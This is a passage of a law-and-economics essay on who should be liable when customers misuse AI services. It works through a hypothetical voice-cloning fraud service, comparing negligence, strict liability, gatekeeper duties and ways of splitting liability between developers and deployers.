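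Compulsory insurance is more promising for such firms than for fraudsters, because an insurer can inspect a firm's safeguards and set the premium accordingly. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, studies of environmental liability found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms behave as the theory predicts, and that compulsory insurance can improve the results. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, Shavell (2005) cautions that insurance weakens the incentive to be careful if insurers cannot observe a firm's care, and that asset or insurance requirements can keep small firms out of the market.

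It is also unclear how far liability should extend. Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented lorry in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and Hay and Spier ask whether all three suppliers should have been liable. A cloned-voice fraud may similarly involve a telephone company and a bank as well as the voice service. Hay and Spier's model has only one manufacturer, so it does not show how to choose among several companies.

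Hay and Spier's model assumes that manufacturers lose control of a product once they sell it, and this is the assumption that fits hosted AI services worst. It holds for a gun or an open-weight model, but a hosted voice-cloning service handles every request and can close an account at any time, so its position is somewhere between a gunmaker's and an employer's. The case for holding it liable is therefore stronger than in the model, because it can act against particular customers as well as make the product safer for everyone.

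### A firm that can remove its dangerous customers

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a firm with this kind of control. The platform charges businesses, such as advertisers, for access to the public. Some businesses are harmful, and the platform can pay to detect and block a fraction of them. In the case of voice cloning, the platform is the cloning service, the businesses are its customers, and the public are the people fraudsters call.

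The platform can keep harmful customers out through its price only if they would be the first to leave when it rises. That happens if their expected payment for each harm exceeds

*t* = (*g*₁ − *g*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are what harmful and honest customers gain from using the service, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their chances of causing harm. Suppose honest customers of the voice-cloning service value it at $100 a year and never cause harm, while each fraudster gains $4,000 and always does. The threshold *t* is then $3,900. The fraudsters' expected payment is $100, so honest customers would leave long before fraudsters did, and the service has to find and block the fraudsters instead.

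With no liability, Hua and Spier's platform does not bother to look for them, because they pay the same fee as everyone else. Making it liable gives it a reason to look. But they find that when harmful customers are this hard to deter, the platform should pay *less* than the full shortfall, or it will spend too much on blocking them. When honest customers never cause harm and harmful ones always do, the best payment comes to

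*h* − *g*₁ + *g*₂

which in the example is $10,000 − $4,000 + $100, or $6,100 per fraud instead of $9,900. The last term makes up for the $100 fee that the service loses when it blocks a fraudster.

The $4,000 is subtracted because Hua and Spier count harmful customers' gains as a benefit to society. This is reasonable for a business whose product is useful but too risky, but much harder to defend for a fraudster's takings, which Stigler would have left out. If those takings are not counted, the best payment is $10,100, slightly more than the full shortfall. So in cases of deliberate fraud, Hua and Spier's model gives little reason to make the service pay less than the fraudster leaves unpaid.

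A platform's liability should be lower if its potential victims can protect themselves. Shoppers who expect a retail site to carry dangerous goods will pay less for what it sells, which gives the site a reason to remove bad sellers even without liability. People who get a call from a cloned voice never chose to deal with the voice-cloning service, so this incentive does not protect them.

Hua and Spier also relax some of their assumptions. If the platform sometimes blocks honest customers by mistake, it loses their fees and becomes more reluctant to look for harmful ones, so its liability should be at least as high as before. The best level of liability can be lower when platforms compete than when one has a monopoly. Legal costs can raise or lower it. Making the platform pay more may lead victims to sue when they otherwise would not, but if the lawsuits cost more than the improvement in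 the platform's behaviour is worth, it may be best not to hold the platform liable at all.

Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, is more doubtful about holding online marketplaces liable. In his model, marketplace liability weakens sellers' own incentive to make safe products, and it is less likely to benefit consumers when sellers are judgment-proof. The policy works better if the marketplace also invests in screening out judgment-proof sellers, because liability then encourages it to screen more. Weakened incentives matter less with a fraudster than with a seller who might otherwise have made better goods, because the fraudster's expected payment is only $100 to begin with, which gives him little incentive to lose.

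## When should a firm answer for what its users do?

In Hua and Spier's model, liability can lead a service to look for its dangerous customers, but the model does not establish which firms the law should make liable. Few people think a telephone company should pay for a fraud because it carried the fraudster's call, or a shop because it sold him his laptop. A firm is a *gatekeeper* if it is not the wrongdoer but can prevent the wrong by withholding its service. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should punish such parties. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

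### How a hosted AI service measures up

Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In plainer words:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers will deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
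- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs that gatekeeping imposes on innocent people.

The voice-cloning service easily meets the condition about penalties, since fraudsters who use it stand to make $4,000 and expect to lose $100. The threat of arrest may more easily deter other misusers, such as someone who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague, so there is less need to involve the firm.

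Firms have some reasons of their own to prevent misuse. ElevenLabs screens voice samples, and X restricted Grok after a public outcry. But most of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports checked skipped basic precautions. A firm also has less reason to protect bystanders, such as the people fraudsters call, than its own customers. Spier and Van Loo (2025), writing about online platforms, analyse the incentives to protect each group separately.

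Reliability is the hardest condition for an AI service to meet. Kraakman observed in his later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), that gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can find someone else to deal with. A fraudster rejected by one voice service can try another, and if every service rejects him he can run an open-weight model on his own computer. Some will not bother. Most customers of the seized booters did not follow the services to their new addresses, although the number of attacks recovered anyway. So a hosted service can reliably keep fraudsters off its own system but has much less control over whether they commit fraud.

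How hard it is to detect misuse depends on what the law asks the firm to do. Kraakman distinguished *bouncers*, who turn away people who fail a simple test, from *chaperones*, who watch a client closely over time, and *whistleblowers*, who tell the authorities. Zittrain thought the chaperone's role was a poor fit for the message boards of the 1990s, whose operators would have had to judge whether each post was true. A hosted AI service is better placed to be a chaperone, because it already processes every request and can filter out scam scripts. But it cannot see a customer's purpose, so it will sometimes block legitimate customers.

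### The price of refusing honest customers

Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) describes two effects of holding gatekeepers liable. They raise their prices, which may drive away only the law-abiding clients, as in Hay and Spier's bad case. They also start monitoring their clients, which is the purpose of the liability. Monitoring also harms innocent people. Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* argues that full liability would lead internet providers to censor too much, because their incentives differ from those of their users.

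Suppose the hypothetical voice-cloning service can buy a screening system that blocks suspicious accounts, and can then make it stricter. An honest customer values the service at $100 a year and loses that much if the system blocks him by mistake.

| Per year | Standard screening | Added by stricter screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds stopped | 600 | 150 |
| Victims' losses avoided | $6 million | $1.5 million |
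| Cost of running the system | $2 million | $1 million |
| Honest customers wrongly blocked | about 10,000 | about 40,000 |
| What those customers lose | $1 million | $4 million |
| Total cost | $3 million | $5 million |

In economic terms, reasonable care requires a precaution if it prevents more harm than it costs. Each additional precaution has to be judged by its own added cost and the further harm it prevents. Without any screening, fraud costs $10 million a year. Standard screening prevents $6 million of that for $3 million, so a service without it is negligent. Stricter screening prevents another $1.5 million for another $5 million, so a service can decline it and still be taking reasonable care. The remaining fraud and the screening together cost $7 million with the standard system and $10.5 million with the stricter one, which is worse than having no screening.

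These results depend on how many blocked fraudsters go elsewhere and defraud someone anyway. If a third of the 600 do, standard screening prevents only $4 million of harm. If half do, it prevents $3 million and is no longer worth having. A court would have trouble noticing this displacement, because the victim in front of it would have been safe if the service had screened. Appeals make screening more worthwhile, because over-blocking costs less if a blocked customer can get back in by reading a script aloud. Even so, seven out of every eight wrongly blocked customers would have to get back in before the stricter system broke even.

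Under residual liability, each fraud costs the service $9,900, so stricter screening would save it about $1,485,000 and cost $1 million to run. When the service blocks an honest customer, it loses only the profit it made from him, not the $100 he valued the service at. If that profit is also $100, blocking 40,000 honest customers costs it $4 million, so it rejects the stricter system. If the profit is $10, blocking them costs it $400,000, so it adopts the system and gains $85,000 a year, while the honest customers it blocks lose $4 million.

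Under strict liability, the service over-blocks if its profit per customer is less than about $12 a year. Many AI services earn less than that from free-tier users, and competition pushes profits down, so strict liability could produce a lot of over-blocking. Hamdani's argument is less worrying for firms that keep most of the value their customers get.

Banks are an example of gatekeepers who refuse too many people. Huang's dissertation on gatekeepers describes how banks liable for money laundering have withdrawn from Caribbean countries instead of checking customers there. The people they drop often have little access to banking already. Huang also notes that competing gatekeepers may tighten their checks merely to push wrongdoers towards their rivals. If every voice service did this, each would spend more on screening, but the fraudsters would be spread among them much as before.

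### Is it fair to blame the intermediary?

Some critics would object to liability even if the calculation favoured it. Alzola (2017), in *Beware of the Watchdog*, argues that gatekeeper liability may be morally objectionable because it targets intermediaries instead of the wrongdoers. In his account, a gatekeeper's duty arises only because someone else has failed in a prior duty not to harm others. He also worries about how this role affects a profession. Auditors who have to police their clients may avoid risky ones, and some small companies have found it harder to engage a large audit firm.

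The objection is strong against making a careful firm pay for everything its customers do. A voice service that screens as well as it reasonably can has wronged nobody, and neither have the honest customers who would bear the $9.9 million bill in the earlier example. The objection is weaker when a firm left out a cheap precaution, because the firm then answers for its own failure and the fraudster still answers for the fraud. A voice service is also more closely involved than an auditor, since it made the false voice that deceived the victim.

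### Should a careful firm pay anyway?

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers of the most advanced AI systems should answer for harm their users cause. He wants courts to treat developing these systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm even if they took precautions. He imagines a developer that does all the standard safety testing before releasing a model. Someone then *jailbreaks* the model, meaning he tricks it into ignoring its safeguards, and uses it to run an enormous internet scam. Under negligence law, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

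Weil attributes this to the narrow questions that courts ask. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. It would similarly ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model. Strict liability would leave that second question to the developer, which knows more about the model than any regulator. In response to the comparison with guns, Weil writes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already building safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones.

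Another law professor, Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes the main reply in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the developer would collect only a small part of the benefit that everyone else got from the lessons. Weil answers that if the benefits of AI exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost. He has also suggested subsidies for benefits that developers cannot capture.

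Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy would not address the problem. When a user asks for code that a criminal could also use, the developer gains almost nothing by supplying it and risks a lawsuit, and a grant to the company as a whole changes neither fact. The developer therefore over-blocks by refusing answers, just as firms over-block by refusing customers. Over-blocking matters less where few honest people want the dangerous capability. A model that can design new pathogens could refuse nearly every request to do so without much loss, so the case for strict liability is strongest there. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could separate such capabilities from others, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

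He also disputes Weil's account of negligence. Courts sometimes find it careless to sell a product at all. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, for example, has said that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On this reading, the developer of Weil's jailbroken model could be liable without a new rule if a jury thought it should have held the model back. It is unclear how often juries would think so.

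### Harm too large to pay for

Strict liability deters a firm less when the harm could exceed everything the firm owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three levels of safety or do nothing. The first three columns below show his figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

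| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Average harm to others | Developer's cost under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are clearly best for society. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic ones because it can lose at most $5 billion, so further safety measures would reduce its losses by less than they cost. Under negligence, a court might treat the advanced measures as reasonable care. The developer would then upgrade, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than spending $10 million and facing an average loss of $50 million.

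Ramakrishnan expects negligence liability to encourage the comprehensive measures too, but by his own numbers it would not if the developer cares only about money. Meeting that standard costs $200 million, while adopting only the basic measures costs $60 million on average. Negligence liability therefore does better than strict liability here, but it can still leave a large gap between what the developer does and what it should do.

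Weil's remedy is punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the risk as well as the harm. This works only if such near misses are common. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure if there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, but only ten times larger if there were ten. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that did not happen.

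### A wider form of negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but wants courts to extend it. American negligence law usually compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. A woman tricked by a cloned voice into sending $10,000 might therefore have no claim against the voice-cloning service, however careless it was. He proposes also requiring developers to take care that their models do not cause financial or emotional harm through behavior that would be a serious wrong if a person did it.

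This would help someone whom an AI sales agent defrauded without being told to. It may not help the victim of the voice-cloning fraud, because the model only read out a customer's script. He also proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, the victim should be able to take her case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. A voice service that cloned a famous banker's voice and read out a request for passwords might count as plainly malfunctioning, but one that cloned an unknown man's voice asking his mother for help probably would not.

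Ramakrishnan rejects both general strict liability and no liability for deliberate misuse, but leaves open how far the developer's duty should go. One possible rule, based on the screening example, is to require each precaution that prevents enough harm to outweigh its burdens, including the burden on honest people it turns away.

A victim must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the fraud against her. Standard screening stops 600 of the 1,000 frauds, so any victim of a service without it can argue that it would probably have stopped hers. The service could therefore have to compensate all 1,000 victims. Stricter screening would stop 150 of the remaining 400 frauds, or 37.5%, so no victim could argue that it would probably have stopped hers.

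This gives negligence an advantage when many frauds are untraceable. Suppose victims can trace only half the frauds to the service, and the service makes $100 a year from each honest customer. Under strict liability, standard screening would save the service $2.97 million and cost it about $3 million, so it wouldn't screen, even though society would be better off if it did. Under negligence, the service would screen, because it would owe $4.95 million in damages for 500 frauds if it didn't and nothing if it did.

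Victims are worse off under a negligence rule. Once the service screens properly, the 400 people fraudsters still reach lose about $4 million a year and cannot recover it from the service. A court may also set the wrong standard, because it hears from the victim but not from the 10,000 blocked customers.

### Leaving it to the user

The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, by Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law. Its best argument is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. A brokerage has a compliance department, and even a private investor can get legal advice about his specific plan, whereas the AI provider would need a programme to guard against every possible violation. Solowey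 adds that because providers are rich and easy to find, they would regularly end up paying in place of the people directly responsible.

That argument is persuasive for users who want to obey the law. A broker who breaks a disclosure rule by accident was much better placed than the model's developer to check it. But a fraudster will not seek legal advice, because he already knows that fraud is illegal. He could prevent the harm at no cost by not committing the crime, and someone else needs to be held liable only because he will not. Among the parties who might respond to liability, the service may well be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

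Solowey also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that full liability for every output would probably bankrupt AI providers. This is a stronger argument against strict liability than against negligence. Solowey notes that the bill spares providers from liability if they take reasonable preventive steps, although the then chair of the US securities regulator interpreted it as imposing strict liability.

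### Protection for certified firms

A *safe harbour* protects a firm from liability if the firm meets stated conditions. In 2025 the American policy analyst Dean Ball proposed one for developers of the most advanced models. The government would license and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect these developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse.

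Certification is attractive because firms would know in advance what they had to do. In the screening example, a certifier could require the standard system but not the stricter one, and no jury would decide years later that the service should have bought both. Specialists could also update the conditions faster than courts, which matters when a safeguard may be obsolete within months.

Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, though, which could compromise the certifiers' checks. Auditors also depend on the clients they check, and their failures before the energy company Enron collapsed are a standard example of gatekeeping gone wrong. Certifiers competing for business may offer easy conditions unless the government withdraws licences from lax ones. A certified firm would also have little legal reason to adopt a cheap new safeguard before its certifier required it, whereas under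 a negligence rule a court might ask why it had not. A safe harbour gives victims nothing unless it comes with a compensation fund or compulsory insurance.

### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Whatever the liability rule, a service's records may be the best way to catch its criminal users. If logs made a fraudster ten times as likely to be punished, the sanction needed to deter him would fall to a tenth of its size. But those records also show which service he used.

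Kraakman's survey explains Arlen's 1994 argument that companies may avoid monitoring their employees. Monitoring reduces a company's expected liability by preventing some crimes, but increases it by making the rest easier to prove. If the second effect is larger, the company will monitor too little or not at all. Suppose that without monitoring, victims can trace a tenth of the 1,000 voice frauds to the service. Monitoring would prevent 300 of them and make half of the remaining 700 traceable, raising the number of traceable frauds from 100 to 350.

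| Per year | No monitoring | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds | 1,000 | 700 |
| Frauds traced to the service | 100 | 350 |
| Service's bill at $9,900 per traced fraud | $1 million | $3.5 million |
| Service's bill if the payment varies with the chance of tracing | $9.9 million | $6.9 million |

If the payment were fixed, preventing $3 million of harm would add $2.5 million to the service's bill. This problem is probably worse for AI services than for employers, because someone cheated by a salesman usually knows which company employs him, while someone who hears a cloned voice doesn't know which service made it.

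Arlen and Kraakman argued in 1997 that a firm may threaten to investigate every wrong, but once a wrong has happened, investigating it brings the firm only expense and liability. Wrongdoers who understand this will ignore the threat. For example, a voice service's warning that it can trace every recording will do little to deter fraudsters who doubt that it ever does.

Early internet companies also risked more liability if they screened what their users posted. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable for a defamatory newsletter in one of its online libraries, because it saw the company as a passive distributor. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher of its users' messages because it had promised a family service and screened out objectionable posts. The court accepted that Prodigy might respond by screening less. A 1996 statute superseded the Prodigy decision, as Zittrain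 recounts.

Liability may also affect how AI developers release their models. Ramakrishnan points out that it is harder to prove that a cyberattack used a particular open-weight model than a hosted model with logs. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore prefer to release open weights, even though that is riskier. He thinks negligence handles this better than strict liability, because a court can find the choice of release itself careless.

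### Rewarding firms that monitor

Arlen and Kraakman considered three kinds of remedy. One prevents courts from using a firm's own findings against it, as when the law keeps a company's environmental audits confidential. A firm is then no longer penalized for investigating itself, but victims can lose evidence they need.

The second adjusts the sanction so that monitoring does not increase what the firm expects to pay. The last row of the table applies the *h*/*p* rule to the service. If only a tenth of frauds are traceable, the service pays $99,000 for each traceable one. If half are, it pays the same $19,800 as before. Monitoring then saves the service about $3 million, equal to the harm that monitoring prevents. However, a court would have to know how many frauds it was missing, which would be hardest to assess for the services that keep the worst records.

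The third remedy combines a duty to monitor with some strict liability. A service that failed to keep and review proper logs would face a very large payment. One that kept and reviewed them would still pay a smaller amount for each fraud, which gives it a reason to find other ways of preventing fraud. The court has to judge how well the service monitored, but it doesn't have to estimate how many frauds went untraced. American sentencing guidelines for corporate crimes work roughly this way, reducing fines for companies that had a compliance programme or reported the offence themselves. Arlen and Kraakman found that more complete remedies are more expensive to run.

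Firms could also have a duty to report suspicions. Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, assesses a proposal, modelled on the rules against money laundering, under which gatekeepers would tell a regulator about suspicious clients and gain immunity in return. He shows that the limits of this immunity are hard to set. Narrow immunity leaves a firm that reports more exposed, because the report proves it saw warning signs, while broad immunity lets a firm report a client and then stop checking him. A workable compromise for a voice service might be to bar victims from using a report as evidence but keep the service liable if it left the suspicious account open.

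Reporting also needs a higher threshold than blocking. The standard screening system blocks 600 fraudsters and about 10,000 honest customers. If the service reported them all, police would receive reports on nearly 17 innocent people for each guilty one. The accounts that only the stricter system blocks include more than 260 innocent people for each guilty one. Being blocked costs an honest customer $100, but a police inquiry could cost far more. The police would also soon stop reading the reports.

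### What AI firms report now

The largest AI firms already publish some of the misuse they find. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It banned the accounts and gave technical details to the authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. These reports show that monitoring finds serious misuse, but because firms choose which cases to publish, they don't show how much it misses. Publishing can improve a firm's reputation, which may be why fear of liability has not stopped firms from doing it.

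A firm can tell the public about an account without telling the police whose it was. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two months earlier it had banned a Canadian user over messages about violence, and had considered contacting the police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones.

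One terrible case cannot show where the threshold for reporting users to the police should be, because nobody has counted the people who wrote similar things and hurt no one. It does show that a firm can have a warning that the police lack, and that the firm alone may decide whether to pass it on. Thresholds based on physical danger would also miss most fraud. ElevenLabs says it refers crimes to the police, but a firm can change its own policy at any time.

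Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it did not disclose the incident, or did not take reasonable steps to discover it. Firms could also pay more if they had not hired independent investigators. These penalties would apply only after a victim had sued and won, so a firm whose missing records kept victims from suing would escape them. Ramakrishnan doubts that the penalties would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs and empower independent parties to check that they do.

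## How should liability be divided between developer and deployer?

Suppose now that the hypothetical voice-cloning service rents its model from a separate developer, as many AI services do, instead of training its own. Two firms could then be liable, and each can take precautions that the other cannot.

The developer decides what data the model learns from, which requests it learns to refuse, and whether to release it for download or keep it on the developer's own computers. The deployer decides how to check customers' identities, how closely to monitor them and how the product works. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers usually have more technical expertise, while firms further down the chain know more about how people use the product. The paper also argues that blocking prohibited content in the model is more reliable than making every product builder add its own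 overlapping safeguards. It may also be cheaper, because a developer that supplies ten voice services can train a refusal into its model once, while the services would each have to build a filter.

Both firms should therefore face some liability, and the hard part is making both pay without weakening the incentives of each.

### Why splitting the bill weakens incentives

Suppose the service uses standard screening, which leaves 400 frauds a year. The developer could retrain its model to refuse to read out urgent pleas for money in a cloned voice. This would cost $1.2 million a year and stop 200 of these frauds, saving victims $2 million. But if the law divides every loss equally between the two firms, retraining saves the developer only $1 million, so it does not retrain.

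In general, a firm that bears a share *s* of the loss will take a precaution that costs *c* and prevents harm *H* only if

*s* × *H* > *c*

The developer will retrain only if it bears more than 60% of the loss. Standard screening prevents $6 million of fraud and costs the service about $3 million, if the service makes $100 a year from each honest customer. The service will therefore screen only if it bears more than 50% of the loss. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split will lead the developer to retrain and the service to screen.

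If the service makes only $10 from each honest customer, screening costs it $2.1 million, and a 35% share of the liability is enough to make it screen. A court could then get both firms to take precautions by making the developer bear between 60% and 65%. But the court would have to know both firms' costs, and the next precaution would probably require a different split.

The law could instead charge each firm the full loss, with one payment going to the victim and the other to the state. Both firms would then have the right incentive to prevent fraud, but together they would pay $2 for each $1 of harm. That would make the service too expensive for honest customers and give both firms more reason to keep frauds untraceable.

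Giving the developer a larger share of liability can also mean fewer users. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models the division of liability between the maker of an AI system, such as a self-driving car, and its user. In the paper's worked example, a maker that owes nothing chooses a cheaper design that needs more human intervention. A maker that pays for all the harm chooses the better design, but then profits more from a price that a quarter of users will not pay.

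### How negligence can help

Under negligence, what each firm owes depends on its own conduct. If a court decides that reasonable care includes the $1.2 million retraining, a developer that skips it owes the 200 victims the whole $2 million, because the service has screened properly and owes nothing. The developer therefore saves money by retraining. The court doesn't have to divide liability by percentage, and each firm has the full incentive to be careful as long as the other is.

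Victims still have to show which firm's failure allowed the fraud. In this example, they can do so with a recording, because the retrained model would have refused to read that script.

American product liability law often works similarly. Courts generally judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the harm at an acceptable cost. Economists who study product defects argue that makers should answer for the risks they control and users for reckless use, except when the maker could have foreseen a misuse and prevented it cheaply. Most of this work concerns errors, such as a driver trusting an autopilot too much, rather than deliberate harm, but the exception for foreseeable misuse fits the retraining example well.

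*Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) instead recommends strict liability for developers, and negligence for operators unless their use of AI is extremely dangerous. Its reasons are that developers know things about their systems that outsiders cannot easily learn, and that strict liability makes developers consider how much AI to supply as well as how carefully to build it. The paper would limit this liability to risks that were predictable when the developer built the system. Its argument is about harm from AI systems in general. When the harm comes from deliberate misuse, strict liability for the developer brings back the problem Ramakrishnan described, in which the developer refuses too many honest requests.

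### Can the firms fix it by contract?

Under the equal split, retraining would also save the service $1 million, so the service would pay the developer up to that much to do it. The developer would accept anything over $200,000, so a contract could get the model retrained. An employer and a salesman can undo a court's division of a fine in much the same way. Li and colleagues point out that bargaining works only if the parties can deal with each other easily and have the information they need.

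That often fails in AI supply chains. If 100 services rent the same model and share the $1 million saving equally, retraining is worth $10,000 to each. At least 20 of them would have to pay for the developer to break even, and each would rather let the others pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a related result in a model of one provider and several competing customers, where the provider may invest too little in safety because its access fees do not capture all the benefit. A minimum safety standard raises investment, although a strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

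The service may also be unable to tell whether the developer has done the work. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this problem using the case of an expert, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system that sometimes produces convincing falsehoods. The expert can pay to check the system's advice, and the developer can pay to make it more accurate, but nobody outside the developer can see how much it has invested.

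If the expert using an AI is liable, she checks its advice whenever that is worthwhile. The developer then doesn't invest in improving the technology, because it isn't liable and can't charge more for improvements that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the expert may follow bad advice because the developer will pay for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be better than making the developer liable only if it gets her to check the advice.

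In the paper's numerical example, the risky option harms the client 30% of the time, and checking catches 80% of the falsehoods. Making the expert liable is better when the system's initial reliability is between about 14% and 65%, and making the developer liable is better above that. Once reliability passes about 89%, even a liable expert stops checking. The best rule can therefore change as the technology improves.

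These percentages don't apply to voice cloning, because the doctor wants correct advice, while a fraudster is trying to get around the safeguards. But the reasoning suggests that whether to make only the deployer liable depends on whether it would then monitor its customers. A service with no assets probably would not. De Chiara and colleagues also find that making the operator liable leads to the best outcome if customers can see the developer's investment, because they will then pay for accuracy. Independent tests of how often a model refuses to write scam scripts might similarly let services pay more for safer models.

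### Rules that cover only the deployer

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a developer might exploit a rule that applies only to deployers. In a simple version of the model, each firm earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each firm adds 0.5, so the product's safety reaches 1 and each firm makes a profit of 0.75.

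If a regulator requires the deployer to bring the product's safety up to 0.9, the developer can add nothing, and its profit rises to 0.9. The deployer pays 0.81 and makes 0.09, which is still better than giving up. Safety falls to 0.9, from 1 without the rule. Requiring the developer to add at least 0.5 as well would bring safety back to 1.

This result depends on the model's assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models competition between deployers and makes different assumptions about the cost of safety, finds no such effect. Neither model covers deliberate misuse, but a law that made only deployers pay for fraud could give developers a similar reason to leave safety work to deployers.

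### Indemnity clauses

An *indemnity clause* is a promise by one party to cover another's liability. It can improve incentives if the party that can prevent the harm makes the promise. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material that its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit Microsoft to invest more in avoiding infringement, since it will pay for its own failures.

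If the developer's terms require the voice-cloning service to cover all the developer's liability, retraining saves the developer nothing. The service bears the full $2 million but cannot retrain the developer's model itself. It could still pay the developer to do so, but it would face the same difficulties as before.

The clause is worse if the service can't pay everything it owes. Suppose each firm owes victims $1 million and the service has only $500,000. Without the clause, victims collect $1.5 million. With it, the developer still has to pay victims its $1 million, because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, a contract between firms does not allocate the loss to the person harmed. But if the developer then recovers $500,000 from the service before the victims can, victims collect only $1 million, and the developer's final bill is $500,000.

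### Who covers a missing share?

Fraudsters usually deserve most of the blame but can pay almost nothing, so the rule for who covers unpaid shares matters a lot in misuse cases. Suppose both firms were careless, and a jury assigns 90% of the fault for the 200 frauds to the fraudsters and 5% to each firm. Jurors may assign even more fault to users, since mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* often shifted blame from the AI system to the user or the victim.

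The table leaves out the small sums that courts recover from fraudsters, and assumes that under joint and several liability the two firms split the bill equally if both can pay.

| Rule | Can the service pay? | Developer pays | Victims lose | Would the developer spend $1.2 million to avoid this? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportionate | Yes | $0.1 million | $1.8 million | No |
| Proportionate | No | $0.1 million | $1.9 million | No |
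| Joint and several | Yes | $1 million | $0 | No |
| Joint and several | No | $2 million | $0 | Yes |

Proportionate liability nearly eliminates the firms' incentives, because the worse the fraudster's conduct is, the less the firms pay. Joint and several liability compensates the victims in full, but it leads the developer to retrain the model only when the service is insolvent. When both firms can pay, the developer pays half, as in the original split.

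The usual objection to joint and several liability is that a firm with 5% of the fault can end up paying all the damages. This objection is weaker if only careless firms are liable, because the developer could have avoided paying anything by retraining its model. The rule also gives a rich developer a reason to vet the services that rent its model, and perhaps to require them to carry insurance. Some honest start-ups would then lose access to the model. In cases of deliberate fraud, I think that loss is probably acceptable, though nobody seems to have measured it.

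### Open-weight models that others have modified

A developer loses control over any copy of its model that someone downloads and can no longer limit its use, investigate abuse or update safeguards, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. This changes which precautions the developer and the deployer can each take.

| Precaution | Model hosted by the developer | Modified open-weight model |
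| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the training data | Developer | Developer, before release |
| Training the model to refuse | Developer | Developer, but others can undo it |
| Withdrawing access | Developer | Nobody |
| Checking identities and monitoring | Mainly the deployer | The deployer, if there is one |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that one person can remove them and share the modified model, so other users may not need either. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

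Fraudsters' ability to switch to a modified copy of the model can change which precautions are worth taking. If more than 40% of the 200 fraudsters whom the retrained model refuses switch, retraining prevents less than $1.2 million of harm. In that case, the developer should not retrain the model, and no division of liability should push it to do so.

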